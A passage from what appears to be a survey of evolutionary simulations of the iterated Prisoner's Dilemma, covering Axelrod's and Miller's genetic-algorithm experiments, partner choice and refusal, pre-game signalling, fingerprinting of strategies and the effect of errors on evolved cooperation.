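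Axelrod also ran the experiment forty times without crossover, so that each offspring had only one parent. Most of these populations still reached the level of Tit for Tat, but only five did substantially better, compared with eleven when offspring had two parents. He concluded that sexual reproduction helps the search. The result supports this conclusion only weakly, because the difference is significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test (p ≈ 0.047) but not on a two-tailed test (p ≈ 0.09).

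### When the strategies met one another

In ten more runs, each strategy played the other 19 members of its own population instead of the eight representatives. Cooperation declined at first, and scores fell with it. After about ten to twenty generations, both rose again as strategies that returned cooperation spread.

Axelrod attributes the decline to the lack of responsive players at the start. Random strings cooperate half of the time on average, whatever the other player does. Against them, a player who always defects averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points per round, while one who always cooperates averages 1.5. Defectors therefore multiply, but as they do, they meet each other more often and earn only 1 point per round in those matches.

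To see how the recovery can begin, suppose that the population has come down to 20 players who all use either Always Defect or Tit for Tat. In a match of 151 moves, two Tit for Tat players get 453 points each and two defectors get 151 each. When the two types meet, Tit for Tat gets 150 and the defector 155. The average scores per match are then:

| Tit for Tat players among the 20 | Average of Tit for Tat | Average of Always Defect |
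|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 | 151.2 |
| 2 | 165.9 | 151.4 |
| 5 | 213.8 | 152.1 |

A single reciprocator scores slightly lower than the defectors, but just two reciprocators score clearly higher, because a match between them is worth three times as much as any other match in the population.

How fast they spread depends on the selection rule. Axelrod's rule measures success in standard deviations from the average. Two Tit for Tat players among eighteen defectors are three standard deviations above it. If the rule stays linear that far from the average, each gets four matings, so a tenth of the population provides two fifths of the parents. Roulette-wheel selection on the same scores would raise their share of the parents only from 10% to about 11%. Under Axelrod's rule, a lone Tit for Tat player among nineteen defectors would be more than four standard deviations below the average and leave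 no offspring, although it scores only about one point in 150 less than the defectors. Real populations in these runs were more mixed, which softens both effects. Even so, the timing of the reversal depends partly on the algorithm as well as on the game.

The coevolving runs are weaker evidence than the forty runs against fixed opponents. Axelrod did ten of them, each with 20 strategies and only 50 generations, and he called the populations very small and the generations few. The runs show that reciprocity can emerge from a random start among strategies that all evolve together, but they are too short to tell whether it would have lasted.

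### From three rounds to sixteen states

Ioannou identifies two restrictions in this work. Axelrod's strategies depend only on the last three rounds, and his main experiment pits them against a fixed set of eight opponents. Robert Marks and Miller removed both restrictions in the following years by letting finite-state machines evolve against one another.

The first restriction excludes some quite simple behaviour. Consider a player who tolerates one defection per match and defects forever after the second. If many rounds of cooperation have passed since the first defection, the last three rounds look exactly as they would if it had never happened. A string that reads only three rounds cannot give the two different answers required, while a machine with three states can. Nor can such a string defect in every fifth round, because after three cooperative moves of its own it has no way of knowing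 whether a fourth is due. A five-state machine does this easily. (Grim does fit into Axelrod's strings, since the player's own last move shows that the trigger has already gone off.)

Miller's machines also cannot represent every strategy. By Neyman's formula, a strategy that looks back two rounds needs at most 4 × 4 = 16 states, so Miller's limit of 16 is enough for all of these. Axelrod's strategies look back three rounds and may need up to 64 states, so many of them would not fit. The change of encoding therefore replaced one very large set of strategies with another that only partly overlaps it, and that alone could explain some of the differences between Axelrod's and Miller's results.

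Miller came to the problem as an economist. In 1986 he wrote a working paper on genetic algorithms and economic behaviour, which as far as he knows was the first in economics to use them. He received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1988 and then, according to his biography, became the first postdoctoral fellow of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico. The institute issued the study as a working paper in 1989, and a later version followed from Carnegie Mellon University in 1993. The *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* published the article in 1996, seven years after the first working paper.

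Miller calls the agents in his model "metaplayers". Each one submits a machine that plays the repeated game on its behalf, and revises its choice between generations through the genetic algorithm. Selection represents copying successful players, and mutation, in Ioannou's reading, represents experimentation. Rubinstein's players know the other player's machine and pick a best reply to it, whereas metaplayers need no theory of the game, only the scores and the machines that earned them. The model made it possible to study how players might arrive at one of the many equilibria that the theory allowed, a question that equilibrium analysis leaves open.

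### A machine in 148 bits

Winterrose and Carter (2014), in *Strategic Evolution of Adversaries Against Temporal Platform Diversity Active Cyber Defenses*, describe Miller's encoding in detail because they use it to model cyber attackers. Each of the 16 states takes nine bits. The first bit gives the move, the next four give the state that follows if the opponent cooperates, and the last four give the state that follows if the opponent defects. Four bits can number exactly 16 states, from 0000 for state 0 to 1111 for state 15. Another four bits give the starting state, for a total of 16 × 9 + 4 = 148 bits.

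With 1 for cooperation and the starting state placed at the front, as in Ioannou's version of the string, Tit for Tat looks like this:

| Bits | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0000 | Start in state 0 |
| 5–13 | 1 0000 0001 | State 0: cooperate; stay if the opponent cooperates, go to state 1 if the opponent defects |
| 14–22 | 0 0000 0001 | State 1: defect; return to state 0 if the opponent cooperates, stay if the opponent defects |
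| 23–148 | anything | States 2 to 15, which the machine never reaches |

A string that encodes Tit for Tat with two states uses only 22 of its 148 bits, and the other 126 can take any value, so many of the 2^148 possible strings (about 3.6 × 10^44) encode the same strategy. Any two of the 16 state numbers can be used for the two states, which means at least one random string in about 17,500 plays Tit for Tat. Always Defect needs only one state, and at least one random string in 512 plays it. A small random population will therefore rarely contain Tit for Tat, and evolution usually has to build it from other machines.

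Single mutations can have very different effects. If bit 18 flips, state 1 no longer returns to state 0 after the opponent cooperates, and Tit for Tat becomes Grim. If bit 22 flips as well, the result is win-stay, lose-shift. If bit 10 flips instead, the machine responds to a defection by going to state 9, where its behaviour depends on nine bits that have never been under selection. Flipping any of bits 23 to 148 has no immediate effect on play, so the unused states can collect mutations until a later one connects them to the rest of the machine.

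Crossover can affect two strings differently even when they encode the same behaviour. Suppose the algorithm cuts both parents once, at a random point. If Tit for Tat occupies states 0 and 1, as in the table, 126 of the 147 possible cuts pass it on complete to one of the children. If its defecting state is instead number 15, at the far end of the string, every cut splits the strategy, and it survives only if the other parent happens to supply matching bits. This problem shrinks once most of the population descends from a few strings, because then both parents have the same states in the same places. Like the invented opening history in Axelrod's strings, the numbering of states is arbitrary, but it helps if the strings share it.

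By Neyman's counting argument, the 16-state limit also prevents a machine from cooperating with a steady cooperator until the last round of a long match and then defecting. The encoding thus makes cooperation easier to sustain than among players who can count the rounds.

### Perfect and imperfect reporting

Miller let machines evolve under perfect reporting, where each machine always learns what its opponent did, and under imperfect reporting, where noise can make a report false. Ioannou calls a false report a perception error.

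If every machine in a population cooperates from the start and reporting is perfect, no machine ever receives a report of defection, so Grim, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate are neutral mutants of one another. With false reports, some machines in the same population will receive reports of defections that never happened and respond to them. The parts of a machine that perfect reporting leaves untested then begin to affect its score.

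Noise does the most damage to Grim. If each report is wrong with a probability of 1%, the chance that two Grim machines get through 100 rounds without a false report is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The other 87% of matches end in permanent defection. Always Cooperate ignores false reports and loses nothing when it plays its own kind, but it has no defence against defectors. Whether noise helps or harms cooperation overall therefore depends on which machines the population contains when the errors occur, which makes the effect hard to predict.

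Miller reports that the information conditions in his computational experiments led to significant differences among the strategies that evolved. The 1989 version adds a classification of these strategies and an analysis of how well they performed. Ioannou later studied the effect of errors more closely and found that above a certain error rate, evolution tends to end in Always Defect.

Ioannou's runs started from random machines with up to eight states. The early generations tended to defect continuously, for the same reason as in Axelrod's coevolving runs. Where errors were rare, consistent cooperation followed within a few generations and payoffs rose. This dip and recovery seems to be common in experiments with a random start. It is unlikely to be an accident of either Axelrod's or Ioannou's design, because the two used different encodings and selection rules.

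### How to describe an evolved machine

Populations of 16-state machines are hard to compare by their transition tables, so researchers summarise the machines with a few measures, the first of which is the number of accessible states. Ioannou counts every state that a machine could reach against some conceivable opponent, whether or not that opponent exists in the population. In his example, a machine that defects forever once its opponent has defected seven times in a row has eight accessible states, even if it plays only unconditional cooperators and never leaves its first state.

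Cooperation reciprocity is the proportion of accessible states from which the machine answers cooperation with cooperation. Defection reciprocity is the proportion from which it answers defection with defection. A machine's answer is the move it makes in its next state. Researchers also count the absorbing states. Applied to the machines that have appeared so far, the measures give these values:

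| Machine | Accessible states | Absorbing states | Cooperation reciprocity | Defection reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for Two Tats | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Grim | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alternator | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A random machine can usually reach most of its sixteen states, and both of its reciprocity values are close to 1/2. If a population's averages are far from these figures, selection or the chance success of a few ancestors has moved them. Chance can fix a trait in one run, but it is unlikely to fix it in the same direction across many runs.

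The measures are coarse. Win-stay, lose-shift and the alternator have the same values in every column, although the first reacts to its opponent and the second ignores it. The measures also give every accessible state the same weight, whether the machine spends the whole match in it or never enters it. Ioannou takes a low cooperation reciprocity as a sign of "sneakiness", a readiness to exploit a cooperating opponent. By that standard Grim is fairly sneaky, yet it never defects first, and two Grim machines with perfect reports cooperate in every round. A difference between two populations' averages shows that their machines differ in structure, but a researcher has to look at their matches to learn how they behave.

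### What Miller concluded

Miller drew one conclusion about how information affects the strategies that evolve and another about the method, which he suggested might be much more widely useful for analyzing adaptation in economic and social systems.

The first conclusion is a comparison between populations that differ in the quality of their information, which is the kind of comparison the design supports best. Features shared by both conditions, such as the limit of 16 states, cannot by themselves explain a difference between them, although they may affect its size. Conclusions about the absolute level of cooperation are less well supported, because that level depends on how the algorithm selects parents and how often it mutates them, as the arithmetic for Axelrod's selection rule illustrates. The theory of the game does not determine the right settings for either.

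The model of learning is also an assumption. Metaplayers can copy another player's entire machine, including its unused states, and recombine two machines at an arbitrary point in the string. People and firms can usually see what their rivals do, but seldom the complete rule behind it, and they cannot observe how a rival would respond to a situation that never arises. The experiments show how populations that learn this way would behave, but they don't provide evidence that real players learn similarly.

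Finally, a simulation shows only where populations went in the generations the researcher ran. A population that looks settled may contain neutral mutants that undermine it later. Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof applies to evolved machines like any other pure strategy, so there was no reason to expect any of Miller's machines to be evolutionarily stable.

The second conclusion led to a research programme. In a 1991 paper, Holland and Miller argued that standard economic tools were poorly suited to agents whose world is always new and changing, and proposed studying such agents by simulating "artificial adaptive agents" and their environments. Miller and the economist James Andreoni applied the approach to auctions in 1995, and Miller applied it to communication between players in 2002. In *Ex Machina* (2022), Miller returned to coevolving machines to ask how social behaviour could have begun.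 The book covers cooperation, conflict, coordination, commerce and communication, and has appendices on machines with only one or two states. Miller finds that populations which seem locked into asocial behaviour can quickly become social after a series of small evolutionary steps.

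## 1993 to 2009: changing the payoffs, the partners and the encoding

Miller varied only the reliability of the players' information. Over the next fifteen years other researchers changed the payoffs, the rule for who plays whom, the penalty for complicated machines, the players' ability to send signals, the strength of selection and, finally, how strategies were encoded.

### The reward for defection

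In *Evolving Behaviors in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), David Fogel varied the payoffs and evolved finite-state machines by evolutionary programming, a method his father, Lawrence Fogel, had developed in the 1960s. Parents produce offspring through random changes alone, such as a different move in one state, a redirected transition, or an added or deleted state. The method has no crossover, which would splice parts of two machines together, so the arbitrary numbering of states makes no difference, although it can help or hurt a strategy under Miller's method.

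Fogel varied the reward for selfish behaviour over a series of trials and found that mutual cooperation was inevitable, improbable or apparently random, depending on the payoffs. He concluded that the payoff table predicts which of these patterns a population will show.

The definition of the game leaves plenty of room for such differences. If the other scores stay at 3, 1 and 0, the temptation can lie anywhere between 3 and 6, and the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual condition for repeated play. Some of the quantities from the earlier examples change a great deal over that range:

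| Temptation | Average of Always Defect against players who cooperate half the time | Share of Always Cooperate that lets Always Defect into a Tit for Tat population | Lowest δ at which two Tit for Tat players are in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.25 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 5.9 | 3.45 | 41% | 0.97 |

With a temptation of 3.5, a defector in a random starting population earns less than two cooperators earn from each other. With a temptation of 5.9 it earns more, and defectors need far fewer unconditional cooperators to re-enter the population later. Between these values, the outcome plausibly depends on which machines the first generations contain. A result from a single payoff table is therefore weak evidence about Prisoner's Dilemmas with a much higher or lower temptation.

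Fogel later let the players evolve the length of their encounters as well. Longer encounters often went with higher average scores, though not always.

### Choosing and refusing partners

Axelrod's and Miller's players could not choose their opponents. Every player faced every other for 151 rounds in Axelrod's experiment and 150 in Miller's, where each machine also played a copy of itself. Ann Stanley, Dan Ashlock and the economist Leigh Tesfatsion gave players a choice in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners* (1994). Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues varied the model's settings in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock, 1994) used the model with Miller's 148-bit machines to study who ends up playing whom.

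Each player keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can expect from every other player. A round then goes as follows:

- Each player offers a game to the player with the highest estimate, provided that the estimate reaches a tolerance level. Ties go to a random draw.
- Each player accepts every offer from a tolerable player and refuses the rest.
- A refused player gets a refusal payoff of 1. A player who finds everyone intolerable gets a "wallflower" payoff of 1.6.
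- Whenever a player n receives a payoff U from player m, n's estimate of m becomes ω × (old estimate) + (1 − ω) × U, where ω is the memory weight.

The standard version has 30 players and 150 rounds. Every estimate starts at 3 (the score for mutual cooperation), the tolerance level is 1.6 and ω is 0.7. Fitness is the average of all the payoffs a player receives, so playing more games does not in itself raise a player's fitness. The 20 fittest players survive into the next generation and together produce ten offspring.

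The rule shuts out persistent defectors but leaves room for moderate ones. If a newcomer exploits its partner twice, the partner's estimate falls from 3 to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and then to 1.47, which is below the tolerance level, and the partner accepts no more offers. Mutual defection lowers the estimate more slowly, to 2.4, 1.98, 1.69 and 1.48, so two defectors part after four games. Cooperation raises the estimate again. A player who defects every third round against an unconditional cooperator therefore keeps the cooperator's estimate between about 2.33 and 1.63, just above the limit, and can continue for the whole generation with an average payoff of 3.67.

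The option to refuse partners also gives unconditional cooperators a defence that they lack in forced matches. If one Always Defect player joins 29 players who always cooperate, each cooperator plays the defector twice and then refuses to play it again. The defector can score 5 points at most 58 times, and it gets 1 point for each refusal in the remaining rounds, so its average stays below about 2.6. Each cooperator averages at least 2.96. In Axelrod's or Miller's tournament, the same defector would earn 5 in every round.

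#### Cooperation, isolation, and a few defections first

For comparison, Ashlock and colleagues also ran populations whose players picked partners at random and could not refuse. Many of these populations never reached full cooperation. Few of those ended in full defection, and the rest settled at levels in between. One such level is an average payoff of 2.8, which results when every player defects once against every other player and cooperates afterwards. With random choice, each player plays about 295 games in 150 rounds, and 29 of these pay 1 instead of 3, which lowers the average by 0.2.

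With choice and refusal of partners, cooperation arrived faster, and the early dip in scores that Axelrod and Miller had seen was shallower or absent. In forty runs of 500 generations at the standard settings, nearly all populations ended up either cooperating fully or with players who defected about once against each partner and then cooperated, for an average score near 2.69. Full cooperation did not need long matches, since a pair of players in a fully cooperative population met only 10.2 times on average.

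Under different settings, the other stable outcome was social isolation. Players defected against everyone until they found everyone intolerable, and collected the wallflower payoff from then on.

| Change to the standard settings | What evolved in forty runs |
|---|---|
| None | Full cooperation, or one opening defection |
| Refusal payoff raised to 2.75 | Isolation in many runs; players defect in order to be refused |
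| Memory weight lowered to 0.4 | Full cooperation, one opening defection, or isolation |
| Tolerance level raised to 2.8 | Full cooperation or isolation |
| Initial estimate lowered to 2.0 | Full cooperation only |

Intolerance is dangerous because it removes the partners with whom a defector might learn to cooperate. At a memory weight of 0.4, a player ends a relationship after being exploited once, and two defectors meet only twice. If one cooperator then appears by mutation, the others each exploit it once and it leaves no offspring. Two cooperators who can find each other might do better, but whether two are present at the right moment is partly luck. Ashlock and colleagues tested this by doubling the population to 60 and lengthening each generation to 400 rounds. Isolation disappeared at both of the low memory weights they tried.

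Forgiveness after a history of cooperation also mattered. When the initial estimate is below 3, each cooperative round raises it, so earlier cooperation can partly offset a later defection. With a memory weight of 0.6, a player forgives an exploitation that follows two cooperative rounds only if its initial estimate was at least 2.07. Isolated populations evolved with initial estimates of 1.90 and 2.05, but not with 2.10 or 2.20.

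In 196 runs of 2,000 generations, Ashlock and colleagues let the tolerance level evolve as part of each player's string. It rose to about 2.1 on average, the point above which a single exploitation ends a relationship. Average scores were about 2.8, lower than when the level was fixed at 1.6, and some populations became so intolerant that they ended in isolation. Letting the memory weight evolve had a similar effect.

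#### Bobs and Raquels

The populations with one opening defection were less uniform than their scores suggest. Ashlock and colleagues nicknamed one recurring pair of strategies "Bobs" and "Raquels". A Bob defects on first meeting and cooperates afterwards, and a Raquel always cooperates with Bobs. After a Bob has taken 5 points from a Raquel, its estimate of her is 3.6, higher than for any other player, so it keeps choosing the same Raquel. The first Raquel therefore plays many cooperative games and has the best average score in the population. As her offspring spread, Bobs find more Raquels to exploit once each, and the Bobs' scores overtake the Raquels'. Most or all of the Raquels then die out under the 20-survivor rule, and the cycle can begin again.

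During such an episode the population's average fitness briefly rises above 3, even though no pair of players can average more than 3 each. This happens because fitness is a player's average payoff per game, and a Raquel's zeros are averaged over far more games than a Bob's fives.

This cycle depends on details of the program. In most of the runs, the sorting routine ranked older players ahead of newer ones when they tied. When Ashlock and colleagues broke ties at random, Raquels and Bobs appeared much less often. They also warned that forty runs per setting were too few to show every possible outcome, since four sets of forty runs at the standard settings gave somewhat different results. The broad result, faster and more frequent cooperation than with random partners, held for two machine designs and two programming languages.

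### Charging for information processing

Rubinstein's players care about the size of their machine only when scores are tied. Teck-Hua Ho's *Finite Automata Play Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Information Processing Costs* (1996) imposes a processing cost on machines that evolve under a genetic algorithm. Such a cost is weighed against the points a machine wins, so the size of the cost matters, as it did in Linster's simulations with 26 machines.

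In the earlier example from Axelrod's setting, two Tit for Tat players among eighteen defectors led by 14.5 points over a match of 151 moves. If the penalty for their extra state exceeds about 0.1 points per round, they fall behind and cooperation cannot start from so small a group. With five Tit for Tat players, the break-even penalty is about 0.4 points per round. A penalty that would stop cooperation from spreading can thus be too small to destroy it once it is common.

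Established cooperation has a different weakness, which had already appeared in Linster's runs with a bonus for one-state machines. Any payoff penalty for extra states, however small, favours unconditional cooperators over Tit for Tat, so they spread until defectors can invade. Neutral drift can also lead to this collapse, but slowly and uncertainly. The penalty makes the collapse fairly direct, unless something keeps the defecting state in use.

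### Messages before a single game

Miller returned to machines with Carter Butts and David Rode in *Communication and cooperation* (2002). Players met for only one Prisoner's Dilemma, but could exchange non-binding messages first. Theory predicts defection, because players can break a promise to cooperate without penalty.

In each state, a machine either sends one of a few symbols or commits to a final move. Once it has committed, its partner sees a blank symbol, which shows that it has decided but not which move it chose. The messages have no fixed meaning. A machine that never decides gets −5, and a partner that has decided gets 2. Fifty machines play each other once per generation. For each place in the next generation, the program draws two machines at random and copies the better one. It mutates half of the copies and uses no crossover.

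With four states and two symbols, defection dominated, but cooperation broke out repeatedly. Miller and colleagues counted an outbreak whenever at least 10% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Over 5,000 generations, there were 3.5 outbreaks per thousand generations, lasting 4.5 generations on average, so the population reached the threshold only 1.6% of the time. In a longer run of 50,000 generations, the median gap between outbreaks was about 155 generations, with a range of 2 to 1,537. Without selection, cooperation rates fluctuated widely and formed no distinct outbreaks, so random mutation alone does not explain the pattern.

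The simplest machine behind an outbreak has three states:

| State | Action | Next state if the partner sends a symbol | Next state if the partner has already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a symbol | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperate | – | – |
| 3 | Defect | – | – |

Most of the time the population consists of machines that defect at once without communicating. They use only their first state, and occasionally a mutation there makes the unused states reachable and produces a machine like the one in the table. Against silent defectors it also defects and earns the same 1 point. When there are two such machines among 50, they recognise each other and cooperate, and each averages 51/49, or about 1.04, over its 49 games. That lead is tiny, but selection depends only on which of two machines scored higher, so the number of cooperators nearly doubles in each generation.

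A single mutation that changes the action in state 2 from cooperate to defect turns one of these cooperators into a mimic, which gives the right signal and then earns 5 from every cooperator. Without further mutation, the same selection rule would raise the mimics' share from a single machine to about 73% in six generations, which fits the short outbreaks that Miller and colleagues observed. The mimics keep exchanging useless symbols for a while. Then silent defectors replace them, probably because a machine that uses fewer states has fewer places where a mutation can do harm.

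This is Robson's secret handshake again, but in the repeated game a player can answer a false handshake by defecting for the rest of the match. A single game has no later round in which to punish a mimic, so cooperation lasts only until one appears.

Outbreaks lasted longer and came more often when machines had more states and languages had more symbols. Miller and colleagues ran 480 experiments with 3 to 12 states and 1 to 4 symbols, and fitted equations to the results. The equations give about 4 outbreaks per thousand generations for machines with 4 states and 2 symbols, and about 15 for machines with 12 states and 4 symbols. Longer handshakes are harder to copy intact, and a population may use several at once, so the others still work when a mimic copies one. But by the same equations, populations of the largest machines are above the 10% threshold in only about a ninth of generations.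 With two states cooperation never arose, since a machine needs one state to communicate and two more to choose between the moves.

### Never defecting first

Axelrod called a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect, and nice strategies did best in his tournaments. *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hourigan and Eck, 2004) examined whether niceness also survives when strategies evolve. Each population had 100 machines with 20 states each, and every pair played 100 rounds. Averaged over 100 runs, mutual cooperation dipped during the first 50 generations and then levelled off at about 450,000 of a possible 495,000 joint moves, or 91%.

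Cooperation was thus as robust as in Miller's tradition, but niceness was not. In a run of 5,000 generations, the share of nice machines jumped back and forth between nearly zero and nearly 100%. A population can cooperate a great deal without being nice. Smucker and colleagues describe strategies in ordinary repeated play that defect at the start and then cooperate with partners who did the same. The opening defection works as a password, and in a long match it lowers the score only slightly. They regard it as a makeshift way of choosing partners in a game that doesn't let players choose them.

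Hourigan and Eck investigated why niceness disappears by giving each machine an "IQ test" that awarded points for answering a defection with a defection. When nearly all the machines were nice, the average IQ sometimes drifted down, as expected if unconditional cooperators are neutral mutants.

They then turned 15% of the population into machines that always defect in every generation. If the rest of the population cooperates, a machine that retaliates like Tit for Tat averages about 269 points per match, and an unconditional cooperator about 255. This 6% advantage is enough to preserve the ability to retaliate. Niceness stabilised near its maximum of 85% after about 1,700 generations. The steady supply of defectors thus protected cooperation, much as Linster's recurring mutants had favoured Grim.

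In some runs the treatment failed and niceness stayed at zero, perhaps because the population contained nothing from which it could develop. Hourigan and Eck therefore set up twelve populations in a ring and let some players migrate between neighbours. Niceness settled in one population by generation 80 and spread in both directions around the ring, reaching the last population at generation 800. Without migration, some of the twelve populations never became nice. Hourigan and Eck ran each version only once, for 1,000 generations, and the long runs on niceness were also single runs, so these results are better for illustrating a mechanism than for estimating how often it operates.

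### Fingerprints and the choice of encoding

All these experiments used finite-state machines. To find out how much that choice matters, researchers have to compare strategies with different internal structures, such as a finite-state machine and a neural network. Ashlock and Eun-Youn Kim described a tool for this, the fingerprint, in *Fingerprinting: Visualization and Automatic Analysis of Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2008). A fingerprint records how a strategy scores against a family of standard opponents.

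Each opponent in the family is built from a probe strategy, usually Tit for Tat. In each round the opponent cooperates with probability x, defects with probability y, and otherwise makes the probe's move. A strategy's fingerprint F(x, y) is its expected long-run score per round against that opponent.

The calculation takes one line for a strategy that never changes its move. Against Always Defect, the probe would defect, so the opponent cooperates only with probability x, and F = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Against Always Cooperate, the opponent defects only with probability y, and F = 3(1 − y).

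Tit for Tat takes a little more work. It copies the opponent's last move, and the opponent, when it follows the probe, copies Tit for Tat's last move. The opponent therefore repeats its own move from two rounds earlier unless one of the random choices intervenes. Let q be the long-run share of rounds in which it cooperates. Then q = x + (1 − x − y)q, which gives q = x/(x + y). Odd and even rounds develop separately, so the opponent's moves in two neighbouring rounds are independent in the long run. Tit for Tat's own move is simply the earlier of the two. Its score is then:

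F = 3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = (3x² + 5xy + y²)/(x + y)²

The same method, applied to the other machines, gives these values:

| Strategy | x = 0.2, y = 0.1 | x = 0.1, y = 0.1 | x = 0.1, y = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.40 |
| Tit for Tat | 2.56 | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.46 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| Grim | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Always Defect | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

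In the middle column Tit for Tat and win-stay, lose-shift have the same score, which is why a fingerprint uses the whole range of x and y. Grim and Always Defect have the same fingerprint wherever y is above zero, because the opponent eventually defects by chance and Grim never cooperates again. Yet two Grim machines cooperate for ever if neither makes an error. A fingerprint describes behaviour under constant disturbance, which also made it useful in later studies of noise, but it can miss what a strategy does in a population without errors.

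Ashlock, Kim and Nicole Leahy used fingerprints in *Understanding Representational Sensitivity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Fingerprints* (2006). They evolved players for the same game under many different encodings, including finite-state machines written directly as tables, machines grown from a list of building instructions, neural networks, lookup tables, logical formulas and Markov chains. The level of cooperation that emerged ranged from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the encoding. They concluded that the choice of encoding dominates how the players behave.

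An encoding can have such an effect because it decides which strategies are common at the start and which are a single mutation apart. Ashlock and colleagues had worked out the first of these for their own Mealy machines. Consider a random machine with one state that plays a copy of itself. It cooperates throughout if its opening move is C and its answer to cooperation is C, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A larger machine may pass through several states before it repeats itself, and every additional move has to be C as well. For n states the probability is the sum, over l from 1 to n, of

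(n − 1)! × l / (2 × (2n)^l × (n − l)!)

This comes to 18.75% for two states and 4.9% for sixteen. A random population of 30 players therefore starts with an average of 7.5 such cooperators if the machines have one state and 1.5 if they have sixteen. In the experiments on partner choice, isolation at high tolerance levels occurred with sixteen states and never with one, although the game itself was the same.

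The effect of mutation also depends on the encoding. Any of three single mutations can change how a cooperative machine that uses one state plays against itself, and any of five can do so for a machine that cooperates by moving through two states. Two strategies that behave identically can therefore differ in how long they last.

Miller's result holds under some of these changes. Cooperation also recovered from an early dip among Hourigan and Eck's 20-state machines, and Ashlock and colleagues got broadly similar results from Moore and Mealy machines. But these encodings are similar to Miller's, and the wider comparison suggests that a population of neural networks or lookup tables might have behaved quite differently in his experiment. The frequent cooperation in this research is thus partly due to the use of finite-state machines, not to the repeated game alone. The shared encoding may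 also have determined the size, or even the direction, of the difference Miller found between perfect and imperfect reporting. Testing this would require repeating his comparison with another kind of player.

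## 1995 to 2014: what errors do to evolved cooperation

Miller's comparison of perfect and imperfect reporting raised the question of how high the error rate can be before cooperation breaks down. In theory, errors can help or hurt cooperation. When players make mistakes, every sequence of moves eventually occurs, so a mutant that differs from the residents only in its response to a defection no longer earns the same payoff as they do. Robert Boyd pointed out in 1989 that errors therefore allow cooperative strategies to be evolutionarily stable, which he and Lorberbaum had ruled out for play without errors. In his model, uncooperative strategies can be stable too. But errors also set off retaliation between players who would otherwise cooperate, which can greatly reduce their payoffs.

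### Two Tit for Tat players who make mistakes

Ioannou calculates this cost with a Markov chain over the four possible outcomes of a round. Suppose two Tit for Tat players each make an implementation error in 2% of rounds and a perception error in another 2%, independently of each other. A player copies the opponent's last move correctly if neither error occurs or if both occur and cancel out, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 96.08%. The outcome of one round then gives these chances for the next (the first letter is the first player's move):

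| Outcome now | Next CC | Next CD | Next DC | Next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 92.31% | 3.77% | 3.77% | 0.15% |
| CD | 3.77% | 0.15% | 92.31% | 3.77% |
| DC | 3.77% | 92.31% | 0.15% | 3.77% |
| DD | 0.15% | 3.77% | 3.77% | 92.31% |

Each row and column adds up to 100%, so if all four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Since every entry is positive, the chain approaches this distribution from any starting point. The long-run average score is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

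Any error rate above zero and below 100% gives the same long-run average of 2.25, while a rate of zero gives 3. The rate only affects how quickly the pair's average falls to 2.25. In a match of 200 rounds, the two players average about 2.30 if both error rates are 2%, but about 2.81 if both are 0.1%. The long-run average therefore overstates how much rare errors lower scores in a match of ordinary length.

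### Machines that recover, and what recovery costs

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued in 1993 that win-stay, lose-shift outperforms Tit for Tat. In 1995, they and a colleague calculated how all 16 two-state automata score against one another when errors are vanishingly rare. In that limit, two Tit for Tat players average 2.25 and two Grim players average 1, but two win-stay, lose-shift players still average 3.

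The difference lies in how the machines respond to mutual defection. Suppose that two win-stay, lose-shift machines are cooperating and the first misreads a cooperative move as a defection. It defects in the next round, while the other still cooperates. The first machine scores 5 and repeats its move, and the second scores 0 and switches, so both defect. Each then scores 1 and switches back to cooperation, so the pair loses two rounds of cooperation. After an implementation error, two of Ioannou's machines need one more round, because a machine whose next state depends only on its current state and the opponent's move does not respond to its own mistaken move.

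Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, studied players who receive imperfect signals of each other's moves. When players are limited to two-state automata, win-stay, lose-shift is essentially the only equilibrium that leads to cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because it returns to cooperation after a wrong signal.

Recovery has a price, because a machine that returns to cooperation quickly also gives a defector more chances to exploit it. The following long-run averages assume the usual scores and a rate of 2% for both types of error:

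| Machine | Average against its own copy | Average of Always Defect against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2.98 | 4.88 |
| Tit for Two Tats | 2.98 | 1.35 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.81 | 2.97 |
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| Grim | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Always Defect | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with a copy of itself far better than Tit for Tat does, but Always Defect can invade it with or without errors. A single error rarely provokes Tit for Two Tats, and steady defectors gain little from it. But the alternator, which never defects twice in a row on purpose, averages about 3.8 against it. An evolving population can produce all of these opponents.

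### One reciprocator fails where two succeed

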